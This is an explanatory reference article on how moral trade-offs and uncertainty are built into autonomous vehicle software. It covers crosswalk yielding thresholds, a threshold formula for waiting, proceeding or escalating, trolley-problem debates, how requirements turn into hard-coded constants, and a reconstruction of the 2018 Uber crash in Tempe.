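# Handling moral trade-offs and uncertainty in the design of safety-critical autonomous systems

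## How a value judgement becomes a driving decision

An autonomous system is safety-critical when a mistake in its software can injure or kill someone. Examples include driverless cars and trains, and delivery drones that fly over people. These systems act on incomplete information and faster than any person could review their actions, so designers decide in advance how the systems will respond to danger. In doing so, they make moral trade-offs, which are design choices that give up some of one thing people value, such as safety, lawfulness or mobility, for another, or that shift risk between people.

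Automated driving has the best-documented cases. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within its permitted conditions, and most of its trade-offs look like ordinary engineering. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a highway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. The software could stay in the centre of the lane, move away from the truck, or leave more room for the small car, whose occupants would fare worst in a collision. Each choice is defensible, but moving away from the truck shifts a little risk onto the people in the small car, who do not know about it and have not agreed to it.

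Human drivers make such choices too, one at a time and mostly without thinking, whereas software repeats the same choice in every car that runs it. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an essay by a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, describes this as "algorithms become policy". The essay also describes a trade-off between safety and speed. A car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow to be useful to anyone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes safety as the "non-negotiable foundation" of the company's driverless taxis, but someone at Waymo still had to choose how fast they drive.

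### From sensors to steering

In the classical design, driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects) supply raw measurements. Perception software groups the measurements into objects and classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or traffic cone. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software then compares the paths and speeds available to the car and selects one, which a controller converts into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. A mistake at one stage affects the later ones. If the perception software classifies a person as a post, the prediction software will predict that the person will stay still.

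Newer systems separate these stages less clearly. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, written in December 2025, describes Waymo's fleet as running on three connected neural networks. One fuses the sensor data quickly and locates individual objects. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes as a whole, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to determine what the car should do. Engineers train the three together, so an error in the final action leads to adjustments in all of them. *ML at Waymo*, a slide deck by Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms, Tsui (2026), shows the same arrangement, with camera, lidar and radar data going in and objects, predictions and driving actions coming out. These systems still perform the old functions, even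 where programmers no longer write the steps between them by hand.

A network that learns from recorded driving also learns the drivers' value judgements, such as how they balance caution against haste. Understanding AI quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explaining the company's move away from the modular approach by saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". But some of the values in recorded driving are indefensible. The Conversation cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network that faithfully copied those drivers would do the same. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo talk, Vanhoucke warns that models trained to imitate can become safety hazards when their objective is incomplete or badly specified.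 He proposes further training on human preferences, which requires someone to choose whose preferences to use.

Modular systems are easier to inspect. Waymo's engineers, for example, can check whether the sensor-fusion network found every object in a scene without having to judge the whole drive. Such checks provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some researchers propose adding an ethics assurance case, a similar argument that the system's distribution of risks and benefits is ethically acceptable.

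### Where the values sit

Companies seldom publish the settings of their driving systems, but those of Autoware, an open-source system, are public. Autoware's *Crosswalk*, which hardly mentions ethics, documents the module that determines whether a car should stop for people crossing.

A value judgement first enters the software through the categories of object that the vehicle yields to. Engineers can switch yielding on or off separately for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and objects that the perception software labels "unknown". Switching it off for unknown objects spares passengers some unnecessary stops, but the module will then not yield to a person whom the software has failed to recognise.

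The next step is to set thresholds, the numbers at which software switches from one action to another. The module compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths cross. With the documentation's example settings, the car goes first without stopping if it will arrive more than four seconds before the pedestrian. If someone stands near the crosswalk without stepping out, the car waits for a configurable time, then treats the person as having no intention to cross and drives on. A short timeout reduces the delay for passengers and the traffic behind, but the car may drive on before a hesitant pedestrian starts to cross.

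Perception software sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard for nothing. To reduce these false alarms, engineers can set the module to ignore stationary objects that appear suddenly at crosswalks with traffic lights. This raises the chance of a missed hazard, a failure to react to a real danger, because according to the documentation a crowd or a blocked view can also make a pedestrian "appear" suddenly. Another option cancels a stop if it would require braking harder than a set limit. Uber's test car in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 also ran under braking limits. Both options are hard rules, conditions in software that permit or forbid an action without weighing trade-offs.

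Other planners weigh considerations against each other by adding up rewards and penalties into a score for each candidate action. The size of each penalty is called a cost weight. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a crosswalk planner whose score is the sum of four terms, for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. Because the terms are added, a large enough gain in efficiency can in principle outweigh a loss in legality, unless the weights rule it out. When engineers set the weights, they decide how much of a gain in one term makes up for a loss in another.

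Value judgements also affect where a system is designed to drive and where it stops when it cannot continue. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) points out that these domains mark functional boundaries, not ethical or social ones. Drawing the boundary still has ethical effects. For example, a company that keeps its cars out of heavy rain improves safety but reduces mobility for people who wanted a ride in the rain. Outside the domain, or after a fault, the car falls back to a minimal risk condition, the stopped state it should reach when it cannot or should not continue. Who is kept safe depends on where the car stops, since a car standing in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance.

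### A crosswalk with a blocked view

Suppose a large van stands just before a crosswalk and hides half of it. How much should an approaching car slow down?

Part of the difficulty is factual uncertainty, such as whether there is a person behind the van, which better sensors or a better angle would reduce. The rest is moral uncertainty, which sensors can't resolve: not knowing, or not agreeing on, how much each value at stake should count. For example, people may disagree about how much to delay the passengers for a given reduction in the risk to someone who may not be there.

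*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) simulated this scene on a two-lane road modelled on one at Stanford. The planner was a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The software assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, together called its belief. It updates this belief after every observation and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Here the hidden fact was whether a pedestrian was crossing, and the software started from even odds. It observed whether a detector had found a pedestrian and how much of the road ahead was hidden from the lidar. It could then drive at anything from 0 to 100% of the desired speed, in steps of ten percentage points.

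The values took the form of three numbers: a reward of 100 points for reaching the end of the road, a penalty of 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and a penalty of 5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) with no pedestrian in sight. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, yet the largest penalty in the list is only ten times as big. It is also not obvious why reaching the end of the road should earn twice as many points as one failure to yield loses, although a model like this can apply a penalty at every time step. These were preliminary settings for a simulation rather than a considered ethical position, but they show how easily a number can fail to match the reasoning behind it.

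Thornton compared the POMDP planner with two others. An "oracle" with perfect knowledge of the pedestrian yielded correctly. A simple baseline slowed in proportion to how much of the road it could not see, but did not account for the possibility of a person in the hidden part. It steered around the parked vehicle, sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP planner was too cautious. It slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept so close behind the parked vehicle that it could not steer around it. When the pedestrian stood in plain view, it barely squeezed past the vehicle and then stopped properly at the crosswalk.

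Thornton traces the stuck car's trouble to a steering planner that looked less far ahead at low speed, combined with uncertainty about the pedestrian, and singles out the model of what the sensors would observe as the part most in need of work. The car was therefore probably not stuck because its designer valued safety too highly. An engineer could have got it moving by shrinking the penalty for not yielding, but that would have hidden a factual mistake by giving yielding too little moral weight. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, chooses the weights more deliberately, using virtue ethics to set the relative importance of following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law.

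Autoware handles the same scene with fixed rules. In its basic logic for a crosswalk without lights, the car proceeds without slowing if it detects no pedestrian on the crosswalk. Under Autoware's *Category crosswalk*, engineers can add a speed limit for a particular crosswalk, and the car then slows there even when nobody is near. They can also switch on a feature that slows the car to a set speed whenever a large enough area near the crosswalk is hidden. The software decides how far to check by multiplying the time until the car arrives by an assumed speed for whoever might emerge. With three seconds to go and an assumed speed of 1 metre per second, it checks 3 metres to either side. A child running at 3 metres per second could start from 9 metres away, well outside the checked area, and reach the crosswalk when the car does. The assumed speed, which looks like a plain fact about pedestrians,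 therefore determines which of them the feature protects. But more caution can lead to excessive braking from false detections, which Autoware lists as an unsolved problem in *Occlusion Spot*, a prototype that slows the car for people who might dart out from hidden places.

### When to wait and when to ask

A little algebra separates the factual part of the crosswalk problem from the moral part. Suppose the car must either proceed or wait. Let p be the probability that proceeding is unsafe. Let L be the loss if the car proceeds when it should not have (a missed hazard), and D the cost of waiting when the way was clear (a false alarm). Correct choices cost nothing. On average, then, proceeding costs pL and waiting costs (1 − p)D, so waiting is better when

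pL > (1 − p)D.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(L + D) > D, and so the rule is:

wait when p > D/(L + D).

With illustrative values of L = 1000 and D = 10, the threshold is 10/1010, or just under 0.01, so the car should wait whenever the chance of danger, p, exceeds about 1%. Choosing L and D is the moral judgement, while estimating p is a factual matter that the software can do better or worse.

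The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the value judgement implied by a threshold. Only the ratio of L to D matters, and a threshold t corresponds to a ratio of (1 − t)/t. If a car stops only when its software is more than 50% sure of danger, and nothing else in the system makes up the difference, its designers have weighted a missed hazard the same as a needless stop. At a threshold of 10%, they have weighted it nine times as heavily. Both weightings are built into the design whether or not the designers ever discussed them.

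The car's third option is to ask a person, at a cost c that covers the person's time and the delay. Passing a decision to someone with more information or authority is called escalation. On the road it usually takes the form of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice without steering it. Waymo's cars, for example, request confirmation from remote staff. If the answer is always right, asking costs c whatever the truth is. Asking is therefore the best option when both pL and (1 − p)D exceed c, that is, when p is between c/L and 1 − c/D. With c = 1, the car should ask whenever p is between 0.001 and 0.9.

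| Probability of danger, p | Cost of proceeding, pL | Cost of waiting, (1 − p)D | Cost of asking, c | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 9.995 | 1 | Proceed |
| 0.005 | 5 | 9.95 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |

The band is very wide only because c is small. If staff are busy and c rises to 5, the band shrinks to between 0.005 and 0.5. Once c passes LD/(L + D), about 9.9 here, asking is never worthwhile. Wrong answers reduce the value of asking even more. Suppose the person clears the car to go in 1% of the cases where going is unsafe. At p = 0.5, this adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 1000 = 5 to the expected loss from asking, for a total of 6, so waiting (at 5) becomes the better choice.

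A remote assistant can say whether someone is standing behind the van, which helps estimate p but not set L and D. An engineer who does not know what L and D should be has to escalate that question during design to someone with the authority to set them.

### The trolley problem

Public debate about driverless cars has mostly started with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced. In it, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the driverless-car version, the car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

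The trolley problem is a poor model of the work described so far. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that in 2016 Noah Goodall, and separately Nyholm with Jilles Smids, made the central objection that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain, while designers of real cars deal with risks. In terms of the formula, a trolley case fixes p at 0 or 1 and removes the options of slowing, waiting and asking. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a car makes a long sequence of small choices under uncertainty, and considers a POMDP the most likely model for them. Engineers also could not simply train a car on thousands of trolley cases, because someone must first specify the right answer for the learning system, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Roff wants people to examine the objectives that engineers give these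 systems and how they rank conflicting objectives.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) argues that trolley cases are useful even if no car ever faces one. They are idealisations that isolate the features of an act that make a moral difference, much as the ideal gas law helps us understand real gases although no gas is ideal. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could ram the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd, or it could brake and let the deaths happen. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram. Most people will balk at that, and Keeling concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

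Keeling responds to the point about risk by arguing that a decision under risk needs both probabilities and a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. Trolley cases bear only on the measure, but nobody can calculate an expected value without one. This seems right, and it brings Keeling closer to Roff than their papers' titles suggest, since both think the moral question is what the system should value. Keeling also concedes that algorithms taking trolley cases as input and returning the permitted acts need information that cars do not have, and that they fit badly with software that learns. Keeling thinks the cases should instead inform the people who design the car.

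Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, still use the trolley problem's name but apply it to regular traffic, where cars constantly distribute risk among road users and "hitting the brakes" does not resolve the question. Nyholm reasonably favours using trolley cases as one method among several, but the classic cases weigh deaths against deaths, while the van at the crosswalk involves a trade-off between a small chance of a death and a few seconds of nearly everyone's time. An engineer who accepts all of Keeling's arguments still has to get the ratio of L to D from somewhere else.

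## Why software engineering tends to produce hard rules

Engineers usually begin with a sentence in a requirements document rather than by choosing L and D. An invented example is "the vehicle shall not obstruct traffic unreasonably", which is similar to the rule in many US states against driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic. By the time the car is on the road, a number has replaced the word "unreasonably".

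### From a requirement to a constant

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do. Engineers are taught to make each one verifiable, meaning that someone can check by test or inspection whether the system meets it. Nobody can test "unreasonably" as it stands, because whether a stop is reasonable depends on why the car stopped and who is waiting behind it. So a requirements engineer rewrites the sentence, perhaps as "the vehicle shall not stand in a traffic lane for more than 30 seconds unless something blocks its path". This version is verifiable, but it leaves out the reason for the stop and the people behind the car.

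A test engineer then writes tests that must each pass or fail. In one simulation the car drops off a passenger, and the test passes if the car moves off within 30 seconds. The test therefore passes if the car blocks the exit of a fire station for 29 seconds, but fails if it waits 31 seconds for a passenger with a walking frame to get clear of the door.

A failed test becomes a ticket, an item on the team's to-do list. An engineer can close the ticket by making the car leave sooner or by adding an exception for slow passengers. Whether 30 seconds is too long outside a fire station is a harder question, but no test fails because of it, so it never becomes a ticket. Even if someone opened one, the software team might not have the authority to settle it.

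Finally the number goes into the code, perhaps as `MAX_LANE_STOP_S = 30`, and a condition elsewhere makes the car move on when the time is up. The code does not record that one colleague wanted 15 seconds for the sake of buses, that another wanted 60 for the sake of slow passengers, or which manager settled on 30. An engineer who inherits the file two years later can change the number to 45 in response to a complaint without knowing that anyone had considered buses. Engineers can sometimes use the threshold formula to recover the weighting that a number implies, but not the reasons for it.

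Each step is good practice on its own, and the steps do not always lead to a hard rule. An engineer could give the planner a small penalty for every second the car stands in the lane, which a good enough reason to stay would outweigh. A network trained on human driving may contain no explicit rule about stopping times. But someone still has to decide whether the software is fit for release, and people making that decision tend to use a test with a numerical threshold again.

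### Speeding tickets and bankruptcy law

Even a law that contains a number leaves a programmer much to decide. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, who asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each programmer worked alone with the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor sample above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many, and whether to tolerate small excesses. The car exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no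 except one, who would accept if she could write in an exception for herself.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched fifteen student teams turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that would tell users how the law applied to them, recording over 100 hours of work. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, even when a legal expert had helped, and the participants did not notice the errors. This is the most direct evidence that turning a rule into code hardens it, although the students worked on a short task without the reviews and testing a car company would use.

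Part of the problem is that vague wording often has a purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that ambiguity lets context supply part of a message's meaning, and that legal vagueness can be deliberate. A police officer applying the word "unreasonably" can take account of an ambulance that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. According to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), code is always more specific and less flexible than the legal text it implements, which lets developers build in their own interpretation.

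### What developers of automated vehicles report

Studies of the people who build automated vehicles are few and small, and the best of them concern requirements rather than ethics.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 and sorted their answers into themes. "Requirements debt" is the build-up of outdated, ambiguous or missing requirements. They found that teams have to keep redefining accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty as perception models change, and the written requirements often lag behind the software. New abilities, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, also create expectations about confidence and reaction time that nobody writes down. A threshold can therefore become disconnected from the written requirement as well as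 from the reasons for it.

Learned systems also acquire yes-or-no decisions from the labels on their training data. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions given to annotators, who label objects in sensor data. It was unclear, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. An annotator has to choose, and the choice may affect how a car that yields to pedestrians behaves. One machine-learning expert said that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things. A data scientist thought it contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every detail. However, the study found that companies typically put these guidelines into traceable, version-controlled documents and refine them with feedback, although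 some interviewees' accounts suggested that version control was missing.

Experts do not seem especially attached to hard rules. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 academics and 6 people from industry about a video in which an automated car, taking its passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule, depending on the context. These recommendations came mostly from academics and may differ from what companies build. But if practitioners think this way, the rigidity of finished software probably comes more from the development process than from their moral views.

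In the only survey here that asked driving companies about ethics, *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) contacted 40 autonomous driving companies in January 2024 and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. Respondents indicated that ethics comes up more often in the later phases of development, when many thresholds would already be in place. Their comments on the researchers' ethics tool included requests for more detail and more precise instructions, which suggests that some developers want ethics in a form closer to rules. Among AI developers more generally, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that personal values influence decisions, but that organisations, economic pressure and regulation often limit how far people can act on them.

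None of these studies followed a value question from a written requirement to a constant in the code at a company developing autonomous vehicles. The interviews are reasonable evidence that thresholds become disconnected from the documents that should explain them. The best evidence for the stronger claim, that value questions become yes-or-no conditions, still comes from work on speeding tickets and bankruptcy law.

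### Hard choices

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what makes a system safe. It uses the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, and no single grain seems to be the one whose removal stops it being a heap. Likewise, no particular second seems to make the stopped car's reasonable stop unreasonable. The paper finds three philosophical readings of vagueness behind work on AI safety and policy.

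Epistemicism holds that a sharp boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is. In AI, this view is associated with preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. An engineer who held it might measure how long drivers wait behind a stopped car before they honk. Dobbe and colleagues object that the relevant behaviour can be hard to observe, and that observing it may require surveillance.

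According to ontic incomparabilism, there is no boundary to discover, because there is no objective basis for drawing it in one place rather than another. Its counterpart in AI is value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can rank everyone's values. Value pluralists tend to favour refusal, which means rejecting a system outright, as some critics do with facial recognition. But refusal alone doesn't determine what to build instead.

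Under semantic indeterminism, the boundary lies wherever a community agrees to place it. Drivers in Manhattan and drivers in a small town might disagree about what counts as an unreasonable stop, even though each group is confident in its answer. Dobbe and colleagues associate this reading with research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions. They object that it merely defers the choice between definitions to designers or to the people affected.

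Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not equal. In an earlier version of their paper (2020), they give the example of choosing between a banana and a donut for breakfast. Nutrition and taste have no common unit, yet a person on a diet can still choose sensibly. A common philosophical test for parity is to improve one option slightly. If the two breakfasts were equal, a slightly fresher banana would be the better choice, but often it is not. Chang thinks a person in this position can create a reason to choose one option by committing to it.

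But when a company commits itself to 30 seconds, it also commits the people stuck behind its cars, so Dobbe and colleagues treat such choices as political. This is a problem for the threshold formula, which puts L and D on one scale. If a slow passenger's comfort and other people's delay are on a par, no ratio between them is correct, but the software still needs one. Dobbe and colleagues can accept this because they define hard choices as ones that require deliberation to make the options technically commensurable. They object to choosing the ratio without that deliberation.

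The 2020 version describes such a dispute over a threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. It reported false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour, and concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but it would not settle whether Amazon, its customers or the public should decide how many are acceptable.

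Dobbe and colleagues ask developers to commit to seeking feedback, including dissent, at four stages. The last column of the table applies their dilemmas to the stopped car.

| Stage | Dilemma | The stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the problem | Including enough people while still reaching a decision | Do bus operators and fire crews have a say in the requirement? |
| Choosing what the model represents | Leaving out something important or representing it badly | Can the software tell that an ambulance is waiting behind? |
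| Optimising the system | Meeting the specification and working well in practice | The car passes the 30-second test, but do long queues still form? |
| Putting it into use | Letting people leave and giving them a voice | A passenger can choose another taxi, but how does a driver stuck behind the car object? |

The last row is especially awkward for driverless cars, because other road users cannot opt out. The 2020 version quotes a complaint from Phoenix residents about Waymo: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

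The framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues do not report testing it in a real project. It also gives developers limited help in deciding when to stop consulting. They say that developers must resolve in advance any question that would prevent the system from operating, and leave other questions to the people affected. The stopping time fits neither category well, because the car needs a value to operate but almost any value would let it do so. They also want developers to keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists, which would be a drastic response to a disagreement about 15 seconds.

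### The case for hard rules

A planner may weigh many considerations, but the car must finally either move or stay where it is. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." They also see an advantage in explicit rules, because engineers have time to think when they choose the rules before the system runs, and can verify the system against them before anyone is at risk.

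Hard rules also help people outside the company. A pedestrian who knows that a car always stops for someone on a crosswalk does not have to guess how it weighs stopping against other goals. A regulator can check a 30-second limit against a car's logs, whereas a dispute over the meaning of "unreasonably" could take months. While a hard rule remains in the code, it also prevents a planner from breaking the law to gain efficiency.

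Vague rules can also leave decisions to the wrong people. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines the regulation of tachographs, devices that record lorry drivers' hours. Software helps to enforce this regulation, which is often so unclear that programmers, rather than legislators, end up deciding what is lawful. The paper recommends writing such laws as precisely as a mathematical text. Dobbe and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for vagueness, but they raise much the same objection, that developers are making decisions that belong to others.

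*When logic lays down the law* also considers a drawback of precision. If the algorithm itself became the law, a person could no longer dispute how the law applied to a case, only the law itself. Charisi and colleagues concede that engineers can implement a general term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) observes that rules appeal to engineers because computers follow them easily, but argues that no set of rules is complete. For example, a car that literally followed a rule against letting people come to harm could not brake suddenly to avoid a crash, because its passengers might suffer whiplash.

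Hard rules work best where the car can observe the condition reliably and legitimate exceptions are rare, as with "Do not drive off with a door open." "Do not obstruct traffic unreasonably" is a poor candidate for a hard rule, although the car still needs some limit on how long it stays stopped in the lane.

The code has to branch, but a team can preserve the reasons for the branch. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) proposes specifications of a vehicle's behaviour that remain traceable and allow for changes in the needs behind them. A team could start much more simply by putting a link to a short decision record beside the constant. An engineer who wants to change 30 to 45 would then know to ask about the buses.

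## The Uber crash in Tempe: a one-second delay and an all-or-nothing braking rule

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at just under the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). One operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Business Insider, which published an investigation of the division in November 2018, called Herzberg's death the first pedestrian fatality involving an autonomous vehicle.

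The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and describes its rules for emergency braking, which companies seldom disclose.

### The changing labels

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, walking from left to right across the road. The car had ample room to stop, but the software kept changing its label for her.

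| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
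| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a "goal" typical of its type. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It then had no evidence that the object was moving, which is why "static" appears repeatedly in the table. If a label lasted long enough, the software could assign a goal, but the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

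At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking in that direction. Three-tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked, and the software first registered an emergency. By then the car had slowed from about 45 to 43 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Whose movements the software could predict

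The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Uber had prepared its operators, but not its software, for people crossing between junctions. The operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, and several told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

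Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that anyone at Uber decided that jaywalkers deserved less protection. An engineer could easily write a list of object categories without noticing that it raises a moral question, but Uber's list, like Autoware's, affected who was safe. The categories also reflected only one part of Arizona law, the rule that pedestrians outside crosswalks must yield to vehicles. The law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. The risk fell on people who crossed where Herzberg did, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, beside a median with brickwork that looked like a footpath and signs that forbade crossing.

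In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) argues that a decent hazard-identification exercise would have caught both the missing category and the discarded history. Ladkin notes that without the history, the software could not apply a rule to avoid any object on a collision course. Templeton (2018) similarly argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* that the car did not need to classify Herzberg to detect that she was heading into its lane.

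The changing labels also showed that the classification of what was ahead was uncertain for about four seconds. Engineers could have designed the system to slow down or alert the operator in response to that uncertainty, but in Uber's design each new label replaced the old one.

### The emergency rule

Once the software registered an emergency, it followed a fixed rule. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or braking changes, and people feel it as a jolt. These limits favoured smooth, predictable movement over stopping in the shortest possible distance, which increased the risk to anyone who appeared close in front of the car. The limits were also well below what the car could do. Tempe police found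 that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road.

In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The delay protected the car's occupants and the drivers behind from needless hard braking, but it shifted risk onto anyone in front of the car when the hazard was real. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, so an operator who had missed the hazard had no prompt to look for it.

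After the second was up, if the car could avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

The first of these outcomes must have been rare. An emergency was by definition a situation that called for braking beyond the limits, and at 43 mph the car travelled another 19 metres during the delay. The car could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased by then, for example because the pedestrian had walked clear or the software had corrected a mistake.

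The final step contains the most questionable value judgement. In terms of the threshold formula, it treated the loss from hitting someone as the same at any speed, and the person about to be hit bore nearly all of the risk. Worry about false alarms does not justify this very well. It is a reason to wait until the software is surer that the hazard exists, but the final step depended on whether the car could avoid the hazard, however sure the software was.

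In Herzberg's case, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have started by the time the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### What braking could have achieved

How much difference would braking at 1.2 seconds have made? The following figures are this reference's own estimates, not the NTSB's.

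The logged speeds were 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) at 1.2 seconds before impact, 40.5 mph (18.1 m/s) at 0.2 seconds and 39 mph (17.4 m/s) just before impact. Multiplying the average speed in each interval by its length gives a distance of about 22.3 metres. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed v at the point of impact would have followed from

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60,

so v is about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. A car at that speed has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

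The jerk limit changes the answer a great deal. If deceleration builds from zero at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². After t seconds the car has slowed to 19.3 − 2.5t² m/s and covered 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres. It covers 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds, before it reaches full braking, and is still moving at 15.5 m/s, or 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
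|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

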